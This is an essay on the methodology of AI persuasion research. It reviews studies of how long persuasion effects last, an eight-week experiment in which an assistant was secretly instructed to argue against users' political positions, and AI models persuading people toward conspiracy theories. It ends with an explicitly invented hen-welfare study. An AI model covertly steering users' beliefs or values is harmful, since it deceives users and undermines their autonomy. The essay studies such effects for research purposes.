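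All three groups had just encountered arguments for moderation, so this null result can't show whether such arguments affect generosity. It shows only that no format did much better than another, and by Walter's own calculation the game could easily have missed differences smaller than about 0.27 SD. The game also measures kindness towards an opponent, not views on how many immigrants to admit, and a person can move to the centre on immigration without feeling warmer towards people who disagree.

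Walter suggests that short conversations may change survey answers but be too weak to change even actions that take a little effort or money. That may be true, but these measures are weak evidence for it. A better test would be to offer people a petition or donation on the same subject as the conversation, in a disguised follow-up with an untreated control group.

### Who returns, and what they agreed to

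About 30% of Walter's original participants did not take part in the follow-up. Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start, but they may differ later if different kinds of people drop out of each. For example, if people who disliked being argued with leave the treatment arm, and the chatbot had also failed to persuade them, the effect will look more durable than it was.

Walter checked for this by recalculating the immediate effect for only those who later returned, and it was nearly the same as in the full sample. Returners therefore had not reacted unusually strongly at first, but the effect may not have lasted as well among people who stayed away. A more cautious method is to assume that it vanished among them. If the effect is 0.20 SD among the 70% who return and zero among the rest, it is 0.14 SD overall.

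Disguising the follow-up as an unrelated survey may reduce the problem. People who enjoyed the first part of a study are probably more likely to accept an invitation to "part two", but if the survey appears unrelated, their opinion of the chatbot gives them no reason to accept or decline.

The same secrecy raises an ethical problem. Participants agree to take the second survey, but they don't know that researchers will use it to judge the effects of the first, so they can't object to that use. Researchers can ask at the start for permission to combine people's answers with those from later surveys that may look unrelated. After the follow-up, they can explain the link and let people withdraw their answers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave a similar general notice about the persuasion itself, telling everyone at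 the outset that they might encounter persuasive information. A drawback is that people who expect persuasion may resist it more than ordinary users would.

Telling participants at the end of the first survey that the chatbot was trying to persuade them protects them, but it may undo some of the effect and make any later survey easier to recognise as a follow-up. Waiting a month leaves people holding views that a chatbot deliberately changed. Walter limited the possible harm by running the experiments after the 2024 election, checking the chatbots' arguments for accuracy and steering people towards the middle of the scale. The same delay would be harder to justify if a chatbot pushed people towards a candidate shortly before a vote.

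### How long the effects last

Two large studies of political persuasion also surveyed participants again. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with AI models that argued for one side, and asked those who had talked with GPT-4o about their attitudes again a month later. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had Americans talk with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and asked about their preferences again more than a month later.

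Velez and colleagues ran a pilot on their own chatbot platform. For about a week, the chatbot told some participants that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The researchers paid both groups to bring up the subject, then tracked their views for about nine weeks.

| Study | Time since the conversations | Share of the immediate effect left | Disguised follow-up |
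|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | 29 days on average | Some (statistically significant) | Yes |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | One month | 36% and 42%, in two sets of conversations | None mentioned |
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | 26%, not significantly different from zero | None mentioned |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Three weeks | 58% | No |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Nine weeks | 16%, not significantly different from zero | No |

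The two large studies debriefed participants at the end of the first survey. Lin and colleagues told them that the AI had been instructed to sway their choice of candidate and that its messages were not impartial advice. Anyone who recognised the follow-up could work out its purpose, so it offers less protection against demand effects than Walter's does. But people who know that a chatbot was trying to sway them have a reason to discount what it said, so an effect that persists despite the debriefing is more impressive.

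Lin and colleagues themselves give a higher figure than the 26% in the table. They report that slightly more than a third of the effect on candidate preference persisted, or about a quarter if it vanished among the 16% who did not return. These estimates come from a different method. Let t₀, t₁ and t₂ be a person's ratings before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up. They fitted

t₂ − t₀ = b₀ + b₁(t₁ − t₀) + b₂t₀

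and read b₁, which was 0.34, as the share of the immediate change that remained. Their reason was statistical power. In their simulations, this method detected a lasting effect about twice as often as a direct comparison of the two arms.

But b₁ measures how two changes in the same person are related, whatever caused them. Suppose the AI persuaded nobody, and each rating was a fixed opinion plus a small random error. The ratings before and after the conversation would then predict the rating a month later equally well, so the regression would give each about half the weight. This would put b₁ close to 0.5, which would look like strong persistence even though the AI had no effect. Lin and colleagues' simulations don't cover this possibility, because they add random error only to the final rating.

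Directly comparing people who talked with the pro-Harris AI to people who talked with the pro-Trump AI avoids this problem, but the comparison is too imprecise to show that the effect had disappeared. The pro-Harris AI still raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by a statistically significant 3 percentage points, but there was no such difference for Trump. The study therefore gives some evidence of a lasting effect, though weaker evidence than a b₁ of 0.34 suggests.

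The questionnaire in the social media pilot included a belief about the evidence (scientists agree that social media harms mental health) and a view on policy (the government should ban under-16s from using it). In the group that heard only about the benefits of social media, agreement with the belief was 0.19 SD lower during the pilot and still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. Agreement with the policy view never differed significantly between the groups. The estimates are too rough to prove that the effect on the belief outlasted the other effects, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Even so, someone who saw only the combined score could easily have mistaken a lasting change in a belief about the science for a lasting change in what people wanted.

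### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Every follow-up in the table began with a conversation that researchers paid people to have. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues warn that people may not choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Velez and colleagues' main experiment, the eight-week test of covert persuasion on universal basic income, shows what happens when people aren't required to have such discussions.

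The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction made the assistant argue against their position at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The assistant had no such instruction for the other 1,738. After eight weeks, 632 of those 1,738 had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

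| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes | 0.034 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and none of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect. Drop-out is unlikely to explain the contrast, because about 81% of each group completed the final survey.

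The effect was small partly because many participants never heard the argument. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations. After five weeks it had raised the subject with a third of the group, so the researchers gave every participant a news story and suggested topics about the economy. By the end the share had reached 60%, but some of those mentions did not clearly argue the assigned side.

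It is possible to correct for this. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points among those who completed the final survey. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the average effect across the group is 0.51 times the effect on the people it reached. The effect on those people is therefore

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

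The calculation assumes that the instruction affected attitudes only through those conversations, which may not hold. If half-hearted mentions of basic income also changed some minds, the instruction reached more than 51% of people and the effect on each of them was smaller than 0.07 SD. The calculation also assumes that nobody heard the argument *because* they were in a group without the instruction. This is a safe assumption, since fewer than 1% of people in those groups heard such an argument.

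Even after the correction, the covert effect is only about a fifth of 0.36 SD, so rare exposure can't be the whole explanation. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark in a conversation about something else is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. The assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

Word count alone probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. People who read any covert argument had an average of 2.7 such conversations, or about 150 words in total at 54 words each. But they read these words over several weeks, and the assistant never answered their objections in an extended exchange. The third of participants whose earlier habits offered the most openings were also no more persuaded than the third with the fewest openings, even though they had more than twice as many persuasive conversations.

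The covert effect may depend on recency. It was 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those with an opening in the past week. The researchers had not planned this comparison or randomly assigned people to these groups, but a passing shift of attention would produce this pattern. People in the open conversation rated their attitudes minutes after it ended.

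People rated the open conversation 1.55 SD more likely to be an attempt to persuade them than the chat about autumn, whereas they rated the covert assistant only 0.13 SD higher than the ordinary one. But the two treatments also differed in delay and in the length of the argument, so comparing 0.034 with 0.36 does not show how much of the 0.36 SD was due to demand.

Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. They cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The survey might have been more informative about the open conversation's larger effect, especially if they had disguised the survey. In their pilot, more than half the effect remained after three weeks, but the pilot covered a different subject and its conversations had no openly stated aim.

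The covert result is also a self-report. People gave their views on basic income in surveys they knew were part of the study, and one of the three questions had already appeared every week alongside other policy questions. Some people may have repeated an earlier answer out of habit, which would hide a small change. Nobody had to sign, pay or give up anything, so the experiment can't show whether covert persuasion affected what people did.

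An effect of 0.034 SD is somewhat reassuring for designers who worry that an AI will change the values of the people it acts for, but only if the AI resembles this assistant. Basic income rarely came up because people were mostly asking about other things. An AI that regularly asks Dana how much she cares about animals, so that it can act for her, has a chance to influence her values each time it asks. Her exposure would be closer to that of the people who had the open conversation, and it would be repeated.

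## Separating changed values from changed beliefs and mobilisation

Suppose Dana answers every question sincerely, gives her own money to an animal charity and feels the same way two months later. Demand effects and passing attention no longer explain much, but she may care about hens just as much as she did before the conversation. She may have learned something about how they live, or the AI may have got her to act on concern she already had.

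### One payment, two unknowns

Consider a charity that takes hens out of cages, finds them new homes and asks the public to sponsor its work. The most Dana would pay for one sponsorship depends on the value she places on rehoming a hen (w) and the number of hens she believes a sponsorship rehomes (b):

willingness to pay = w × b

If w is £2 and b is 2, she will pay up to £4. If an AI convinces her that a sponsorship rehomes three hens, she will pay up to £6, although each hen is still worth £2 to her. But if she would still pay up to £6 when researchers stipulate that the sponsorship rehomes exactly two hens, w has risen to £3.

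Researchers can't tell from the £6 alone which of these happened, even if she actually pays it. Economic theorists have long known a general version of this problem. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that choices alone cannot reveal what people believe if their preferences depend on which state of the world is real.

The formula holds for individuals but not always for averages. If one person has a w of £1 and a b of 1, and another has a w of £3 and a b of 3, they will pay £1 and £9, or £5 on average. Multiplying the average w by the average b gives £4. The formula also assumes that Dana values a second hen as much as the first. Researchers can check this by asking about sponsorships that rehome one, two and four hens.

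If researchers measure what people learned and work out how much that should have changed their choices, the remaining change can include things other than changed values. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game in which a persuader reveals facts to get someone to choose one of three policy proposals. In one experiment, they told the people being persuaded what to value (for example, to like AI safety and dislike fast development) and paid them for picking the proposal that suited those values best. OpenAI's model o3 won 66% of the games in which it could see what the other player knew and valued. A program that had the same values and responded only to the facts would have chosen o3's proposal in 17% of those games.

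Changed values can't explain that difference, because the researchers had assigned the values. The difference may arise partly because the program kept its first choice when two proposals suited it equally well, while people were willing to do the persuader a favour. In a further experiment, people chose according to their own values, so a persuader could also win by changing what they cared about. With the same access to information, o3 won 17 of 18 games (94%), but the final choices don't show which kind of persuasion worked.

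### Choices with the facts stipulated

A conjoint experiment extends the question about exactly two hens to several features at once. Researchers ask people to choose repeatedly between two options, stating each option's features and varying them at random. One sponsorship might cost £3 and rehome one hen from a nearby farm, while another costs £6 and rehomes two hens from a farm abroad. The Swiss survey that accurately predicted citizenship votes used this format.

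Suppose that in the control arm, each extra hen raises the chance that people choose a sponsorship by 6 percentage points, and each extra £1 in price lowers it by 3. An extra hen then offsets £2. If the figures after a conversation about hens are 9 and 3, an extra hen offsets £3. Figures of 6 and 2 would also give £3, but they would mean that people had become less careful with money, not more concerned about hens. Researchers should therefore report both figures as well as their ratio.

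The main weakness of this test is that people fill in whatever the description leaves out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about an imaginary country that was building nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The two groups guessed differently about all ten background features they were asked about, including the country's religion, region and oil reserves. Describing its trade, alliances and military strength brought the groups' guesses closer together on those features and related ones, but large differences remained on the others.

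Dana could fill in missing facts in the same way, because stipulating the number of hens still leaves her to judge how bad a cage is. If the AI taught her that caged hens have much less room than she had imagined, she may believe that rehoming one prevents 50% more suffering than she used to think. Her w would then rise from £2 to £3, even though she doesn't care more about suffering than before. Researchers who want to rule this out also have to describe the cage and the new home.

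The same difficulty affects research on discrimination. An earlier experiment told people how good a worker each welfare applicant was, to test whether Americans favour white applicants out of racial hostility or because of beliefs about applicants' willingness to work. When Dafoe and colleagues repeated it with the names Emily and Latoya, this information reduced differences in most of the beliefs they measured. But people still made different guesses about whether the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child, so any remaining preference for Emily could rest partly on beliefs.

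Adding more detail eventually makes a description implausible or tiring to read. A description also can't settle some questions, such as how much a hen feels, because they have no agreed answer. Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking people what they assumed about features the description left open. In Dana's study, if people in both arms imagine the same cage and the same charity, differences in beliefs about them can't explain why people in one arm pay more.

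They also found that people draw fewer conclusions from a feature if they think it came about by chance. Dana might take a high price as a sign of a well-run charity. To make this less likely, researchers could have a computer set the price at random and tell her that it did.

### Correcting the AI's claims

If an AI increased Dana's concern by telling her something false, researchers can correct the claim and ask her again. Concern that came only from the false belief should disappear.

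Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020), in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, tried this without AI during the 2017 French presidential campaign. They randomly assigned 2,480 voters to read misleading statements about immigration by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, the same statements followed by official figures, the official figures alone, or nothing. The official figures brought voters' factual beliefs much closer to the truth. But Le Pen's statements raised the share who intended to vote for her by about 5 percentage points, whether or not the official figures followed.

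Le Pen's statements could have won her support without changing voters' values. The corrections only partly reversed one relevant belief. Compared with people who read nothing, the share who thought that refugees came for economic reasons was 13 points higher among those who read only Le Pen's statements and 7 points higher among those who also read the corrections. Barrera and colleagues also argue that any information about immigration, true or false, brought the issue to voters' minds, which helped the candidate most associated with it. In the control group, people with more accurate beliefs were less likely to support Le Pen, but reading the official figures alone did not reduce her support.

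A correction also has to address the belief that matters to the person. In the *When Information Affects Attitudes* experiments, people named a belief central to their position on an issue, and an AI argued against either that belief or another relevant one they had not mentioned. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, but arguments against the central belief changed attitudes more, and for longer. If a claim about pain moved Dana and researchers correct only what the AI told her about cage size, her concern may stay high because she still believes the claim about pain.

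Corrections can also have too large an effect. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a debriefing lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 19.2 points after an AI had argued for it, leaving belief below its level before the conversation. The researchers measured belief after the debriefing only in people who had heard the case for the theory, so nobody knows how much the debriefing would have lowered belief by itself. Giving the control arm the same debriefing would solve this problem, but it would not remove the demand effect of telling people they have been misled and then asking whether they have changed their minds.

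If everything the AI said was true, researchers have no false claims to correct, but they can give another group the same facts without the conversation, as Barrera and colleagues did with the official figures. If the facts alone increase concern just as much, changed beliefs are the simplest explanation.

### A case the AI never discussed

A changed value should also affect choices about things the conversation never covered. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested for this in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009). They asked 175 students to rank sixteen values, then showed most of them a made-up ranking, attributed to other students at their university, that put one group of values at the top. The students explained why their peers might hold those values and then ranked sixteen different values.

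When the invented ranking favoured values such as equality and helpfulness, students ranked other values concerned with people's welfare, such as forgiveness and social justice, 2.34 places higher on average. Values concerned with personal success fell by 2.60 places, and the remaining groups hardly moved. Among control students, no group of values moved by more than a quarter of a place. The pattern follows Schwartz's circle and is hard to explain as a change in a few specific beliefs.

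But the students ranked the second list in the same session, and a passing shift of attention can produce a similar pattern. In another of the paper's experiments, priming people with achievement values improved their performance on puzzles but made them less helpful to an experimenter. *Priming Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis, found that priming changed behaviour by an average of 0.37 SD, about as much as an openly persuasive AI conversation changed attitudes to basic income. That average may be too high, because several famous priming experiments have failed to replicate, although it remained stable after the researchers adjusted for publication bias. To check whether a shift lasts, researchers should test for transfer again after a delay. Rahman and colleagues did this on a small scale with their new dilemma, and the shift in priorities had faded by then.

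General beliefs can transfer too. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments, with 472 and 1,042 Americans, in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories in the days after the events they concerned, the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Some analyses found that participants also believed less in different conspiracy theories one to two months later, but others did not. The AI may have taught them something general about conspiracy theories, such as how weak the evidence for them tends to be.

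In Dana's study, researchers could ask whether she cares about crowded trout. What she learned about cages doesn't apply to trout, but a new belief that animals feel more than people assume would apply, so the researchers should ask about that belief too. If her concern doesn't extend to trout, she may still have come to value the welfare of birds, or she may not have seen the connection.

The punishment ratings that Teng and colleagues collected come close to a transfer test, because the chatbot was not trying to change them. Overall, the ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversations but not two weeks later. However, among the 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed towards stricter judgments, they rose only at the later survey, which may well be chance in such a small group.

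### Prior supporters and everyone else

If new petition signatures come mainly from people who already supported the cause, that suggests mobilisation. Researchers can check for this by analysing prior supporters separately from everyone else, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

However, a supporter can change values without changing sides. Dana may have favoured a ban on cages for years while caring more about cheap food than about hens. If the conversation reverses that order, her support for the ban may stay at 7 out of 7 while she starts to pay more for eggs. Splitting people by prior support would classify this as mobilisation. Only a question that makes supporters choose between hens and something else they care about can reveal the change.

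Mistakes in the first survey also make it harder to tell mobilisation from a change of mind. If Dana already supports a ban but ticks the wrong box, her later signature will look like a change of mind. Averaging answers from two earlier surveys makes this less likely.

Random assignment makes the study arms comparable among supporters and among opponents, but it doesn't make supporters comparable with opponents. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the open conversation moved prior supporters of basic income by 0.42 SD and prior opponents by 0.22 SD. The covert assistant moved supporters less than opponents, by 0.022 and 0.057 SD respectively. The AI always argued against a person's existing view, so supporters and opponents heard different arguments. This makes it impossible to tell whether supporters were easier to persuade in the open conversation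 or the case against basic income was stronger. The covert assistant also raised basic income less often when arguing against the policy, which might explain its weaker effect on supporters.

### A study from start to finish

The following invented study combines these tests to find out whether an assistant that discusses farm animals changes what people value.

1. **Recruitment.** British adults join a panel on "daily life and technology". They agree that researchers may combine their answers with those from later surveys that seem unrelated, and about half also agree to share their supermarket purchase records.
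2. **First survey.** Two weeks before the conversation, participants complete a five-item scale of concern for farm animals among questions on many other subjects. The researchers use it to identify prior supporters.
3. **Random assignment.** A computer assigns 1,400 people to discuss hens with the assistant for ten minutes and 1,400 to discuss gardening with it.
4. **Immediate measures.** Participants complete the attitude scale again and can sign a real petition against cages. They then decide how much they would pay for two sponsorships. The first doesn't state how many hens it rehomes, so the researchers also ask participants what they believe. The second rehomes exactly two hens, as the charity has agreed. The researchers carry out one decision for one participant in twenty, using £10 that the participant could otherwise keep.
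5. **Purchases.** For eight weeks, the researchers record the share of egg boxes that participants buy that are free-range.
6. **Disguised follow-up.** A survey from another researcher then repeats the attitude scale and the sponsorship decisions. It adds a decision about moving trout out of crowded tanks, which the assistant never mentioned.
7. **Correction.** The researchers then explain the connection between the surveys and tell both arms that an ordinary sponsorship rehomes two hens, because the assistant had often said three. Participants make the first sponsorship decision again and can withdraw their data.

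The correction comes last because it would reveal the purpose of the follow-up. Delaying it leaves some people with a false belief for eight weeks, so an ethics committee might reasonably ask for an earlier correction and a shorter study.

The number of people depends on the smallest effect that the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of finding an effect of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

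n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

An effect of 0.36 SD, like that of the open conversation about basic income, needs about 121 people per arm. An effect of 0.034 SD, like that of the covert assistant, needs about 13,600. For a change in the share of people who sign, from p₁ to p₂, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 people per arm, which is why the invented study has 1,400 per arm. At that size, it can also detect an effect of about 0.11 SD on attitudes. The basic income experiment had a standard error of 0.018 SD with 2,566 people, compared with about 0.04 for an unadjusted comparison. It probably achieved this by adjusting for participants' earlier answers.

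The results in the table are invented. Average answers in the control arm are the same both times, and people's values and beliefs are unrelated within each arm, so the averages can be multiplied.

| Measure | Gardening arm | Hen arm, straight after | Hen arm, eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for farm animals (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Signed the petition | 30% | 35% | – |
| Believed number of hens per sponsorship | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
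| Payment, number of hens not stated | £4.00 | £5.50 | £4.86 |
| Payment for exactly two hens | £4.00 | £4.40 | £4.05 |
| Payment for the trout | £1.50 | – | £1.50 |
| Free-range share of egg boxes over the eight weeks | 50% | – | 51% |

Straight after the conversation, people in the hen arm would pay £1.50 more for the ordinary sponsorship. Their payment for exactly two hens shows that w has risen from £2.00 to £2.20. Of the £1.50, the changed belief alone would have added £1.00 and the higher w alone 40p, and the other 10p comes from the two combined. Anyone looking only at the ordinary sponsorship could easily mistake the whole £1.50 for a change in values.

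Eight weeks later, w is back to about £2.03, but people still overestimate the number of hens. After the correction, the hen arm's payment for the ordinary sponsorship falls from £4.86 to £4.05, as expected if the false belief was keeping it high. The early rise in w could have been a demand effect or a temporary shift of attention. Giving participants opposite instructions about what the researchers hoped to see would show how much of the rise a demand effect could explain.

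Most of the new signatures probably came from mobilisation. Signing rises from 45% to 56% among prior supporters, who make up 40% of each arm, but only from 20% to 21% among everyone else. Concern shows the opposite pattern, rising by 0.1 points among supporters and 0.6 points among the others.

The study finds no lasting change in values, but it can't rule out a small one. If payments have a standard deviation of £3 and 1,000 people per arm complete the follow-up, the 95% interval for the 5p difference runs from −21p to +31p, so the value people place on rehoming a hen could still be about 15p higher than before.

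### Four patterns of results

The invented study gives a mixed result, as real studies probably would. The table shows what researchers would expect if only one explanation were true.

| Explanation | Attitudes straight after | Signing and giving | Choices with the facts stipulated | Disguised follow-up | Undiscussed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand or passing shift | Up | Up, especially if cheap | Up at first | Back to the control level | No lasting change |
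| Mobilisation | Little change | Up, mainly among prior supporters | No change | Little change | No change |
| Changed belief | Up | Up if the act depends on the belief | No change | Up while the belief lasts | Up only if the belief applies there too |
| Changed value | Up | Up if people have the means and opportunity | Up | Still up | Up if the same value is at stake |

The third and fourth columns of results best separate the explanations. A lasting rise in stipulated choices is the best evidence of a changed value, provided that participants in both arms imagine the same facts. If stipulated choices rise but responses to the undiscussed case don't, the researchers have probably missed a belief about hens or found a narrower value than they expected. If both rise straight after the conversation and fall back by the follow-up, the conversation probably activated a value without changing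 it.

### When behaviour does not change

In the invented study, the free-range share of egg purchases was only one percentage point higher in the hen arm. This difference is weak evidence that people's values did not change.

Suppose the share has an SD of 35 points and 700 people per arm provide records. If changed values raised the average share by 2.5 points, the study would have only about a 27% chance of detecting the rise. A researcher who started out thinking it equally likely that values had or had not changed in this way should lower the probability that they had from 50% to only about 43% after finding no significant effect:

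0.73 / (0.73 + 0.95) ≈ 0.43

Here 0.73 is the chance of missing the rise if it happened, and 0.95 is the chance of finding nothing if it didn't. If the chance of detecting a real rise were 80%, the same result would lower the probability that it happened to about 17%.

Even with a larger sample, egg purchases could fail to show a change in values. Some participants already bought only free-range eggs and had no room to improve, while others couldn't afford them. Someone whose values changed a great deal might give up eggs and no longer be counted by a measure that records only egg boxes. Someone else might keep buying the same eggs and give money to a campaign instead. Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing several acts to measure in advance, including some that people can easily afford.

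Counting signatures can also fail to detect a change. In *Beyond changing minds*, information about immigration made people's stated preferences more favourable to immigrants but did not make them more willing to sign a petition. They might have given insincere answers, or they might have changed their minds without wanting to campaign, and the petition result is consistent with both.

### Which person changed?

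The same average effect can come from very different individual changes. Average concern for animals rises by 0.4 points if everyone moves up by 0.4, if one person in ten moves up by 4 and nobody else moves, or if 30% of people move up by 2, 10% move down by 2 and the rest stay the same.

Comparing each person's answers before and after the conversation is not enough to tell who changed. At a test–retest reliability of 0.65, about 12% of people will score at least 1 SD higher the second time by chance alone. If the conversation raises everyone's score by 0.36 SD, about 22% will. A 1 SD rise in Dana's score is therefore weak evidence that the AI caused it.

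Very large changes are harder to attribute to chance. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 7% of the people whom an AI tried to convince of a conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points towards believing it, and 16% of those it tried to talk out of one moved at least 40 points away. To estimate how many of these changes the AI caused, we would still need the same figures for people who had no persuasive conversation.

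Signatures have the same limitation. In the invented study, 35 of every 100 people in the hen arm signed, compared with 30 in the gardening arm. If the conversation put nobody off, five of the 35 signed because of it and the other 30 would have signed anyway, but the signatures don't show who belongs to which group. If the conversation put some people off, more than five must have signed because of it.

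The average effect from a large experiment can mislead designers who apply it to an AI with only a few principals. Suppose one person in ten raises their rating by 4 points and nobody else's rating changes. The average effect is 0.4, but there is a 59% chance that nobody's rating changed in a group of five principals. If exactly one principal's rating changed, the group's mean rose by 0.8. Subtracting 0.4 from everyone's rating to undo the AI's influence would give the wrong target in both cases.

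Researchers can learn more about one principal by measuring that person many times. If they average nine ratings before the conversation and nine after it, and the errors are independent, random error in the difference falls to a third of what it would be with one rating before and one after. This would show more precisely how much Dana changed, but not whether the AI changed her, since she might have watched a documentary about hens that same week. To test that, they could randomly choose the weeks in which the AI raises the subject and compare them with the other weeks. This works well for passing shifts, but a lasting change in her values would carry over into the weeks when the AI said nothing about hens, so the comparison would not detect it.
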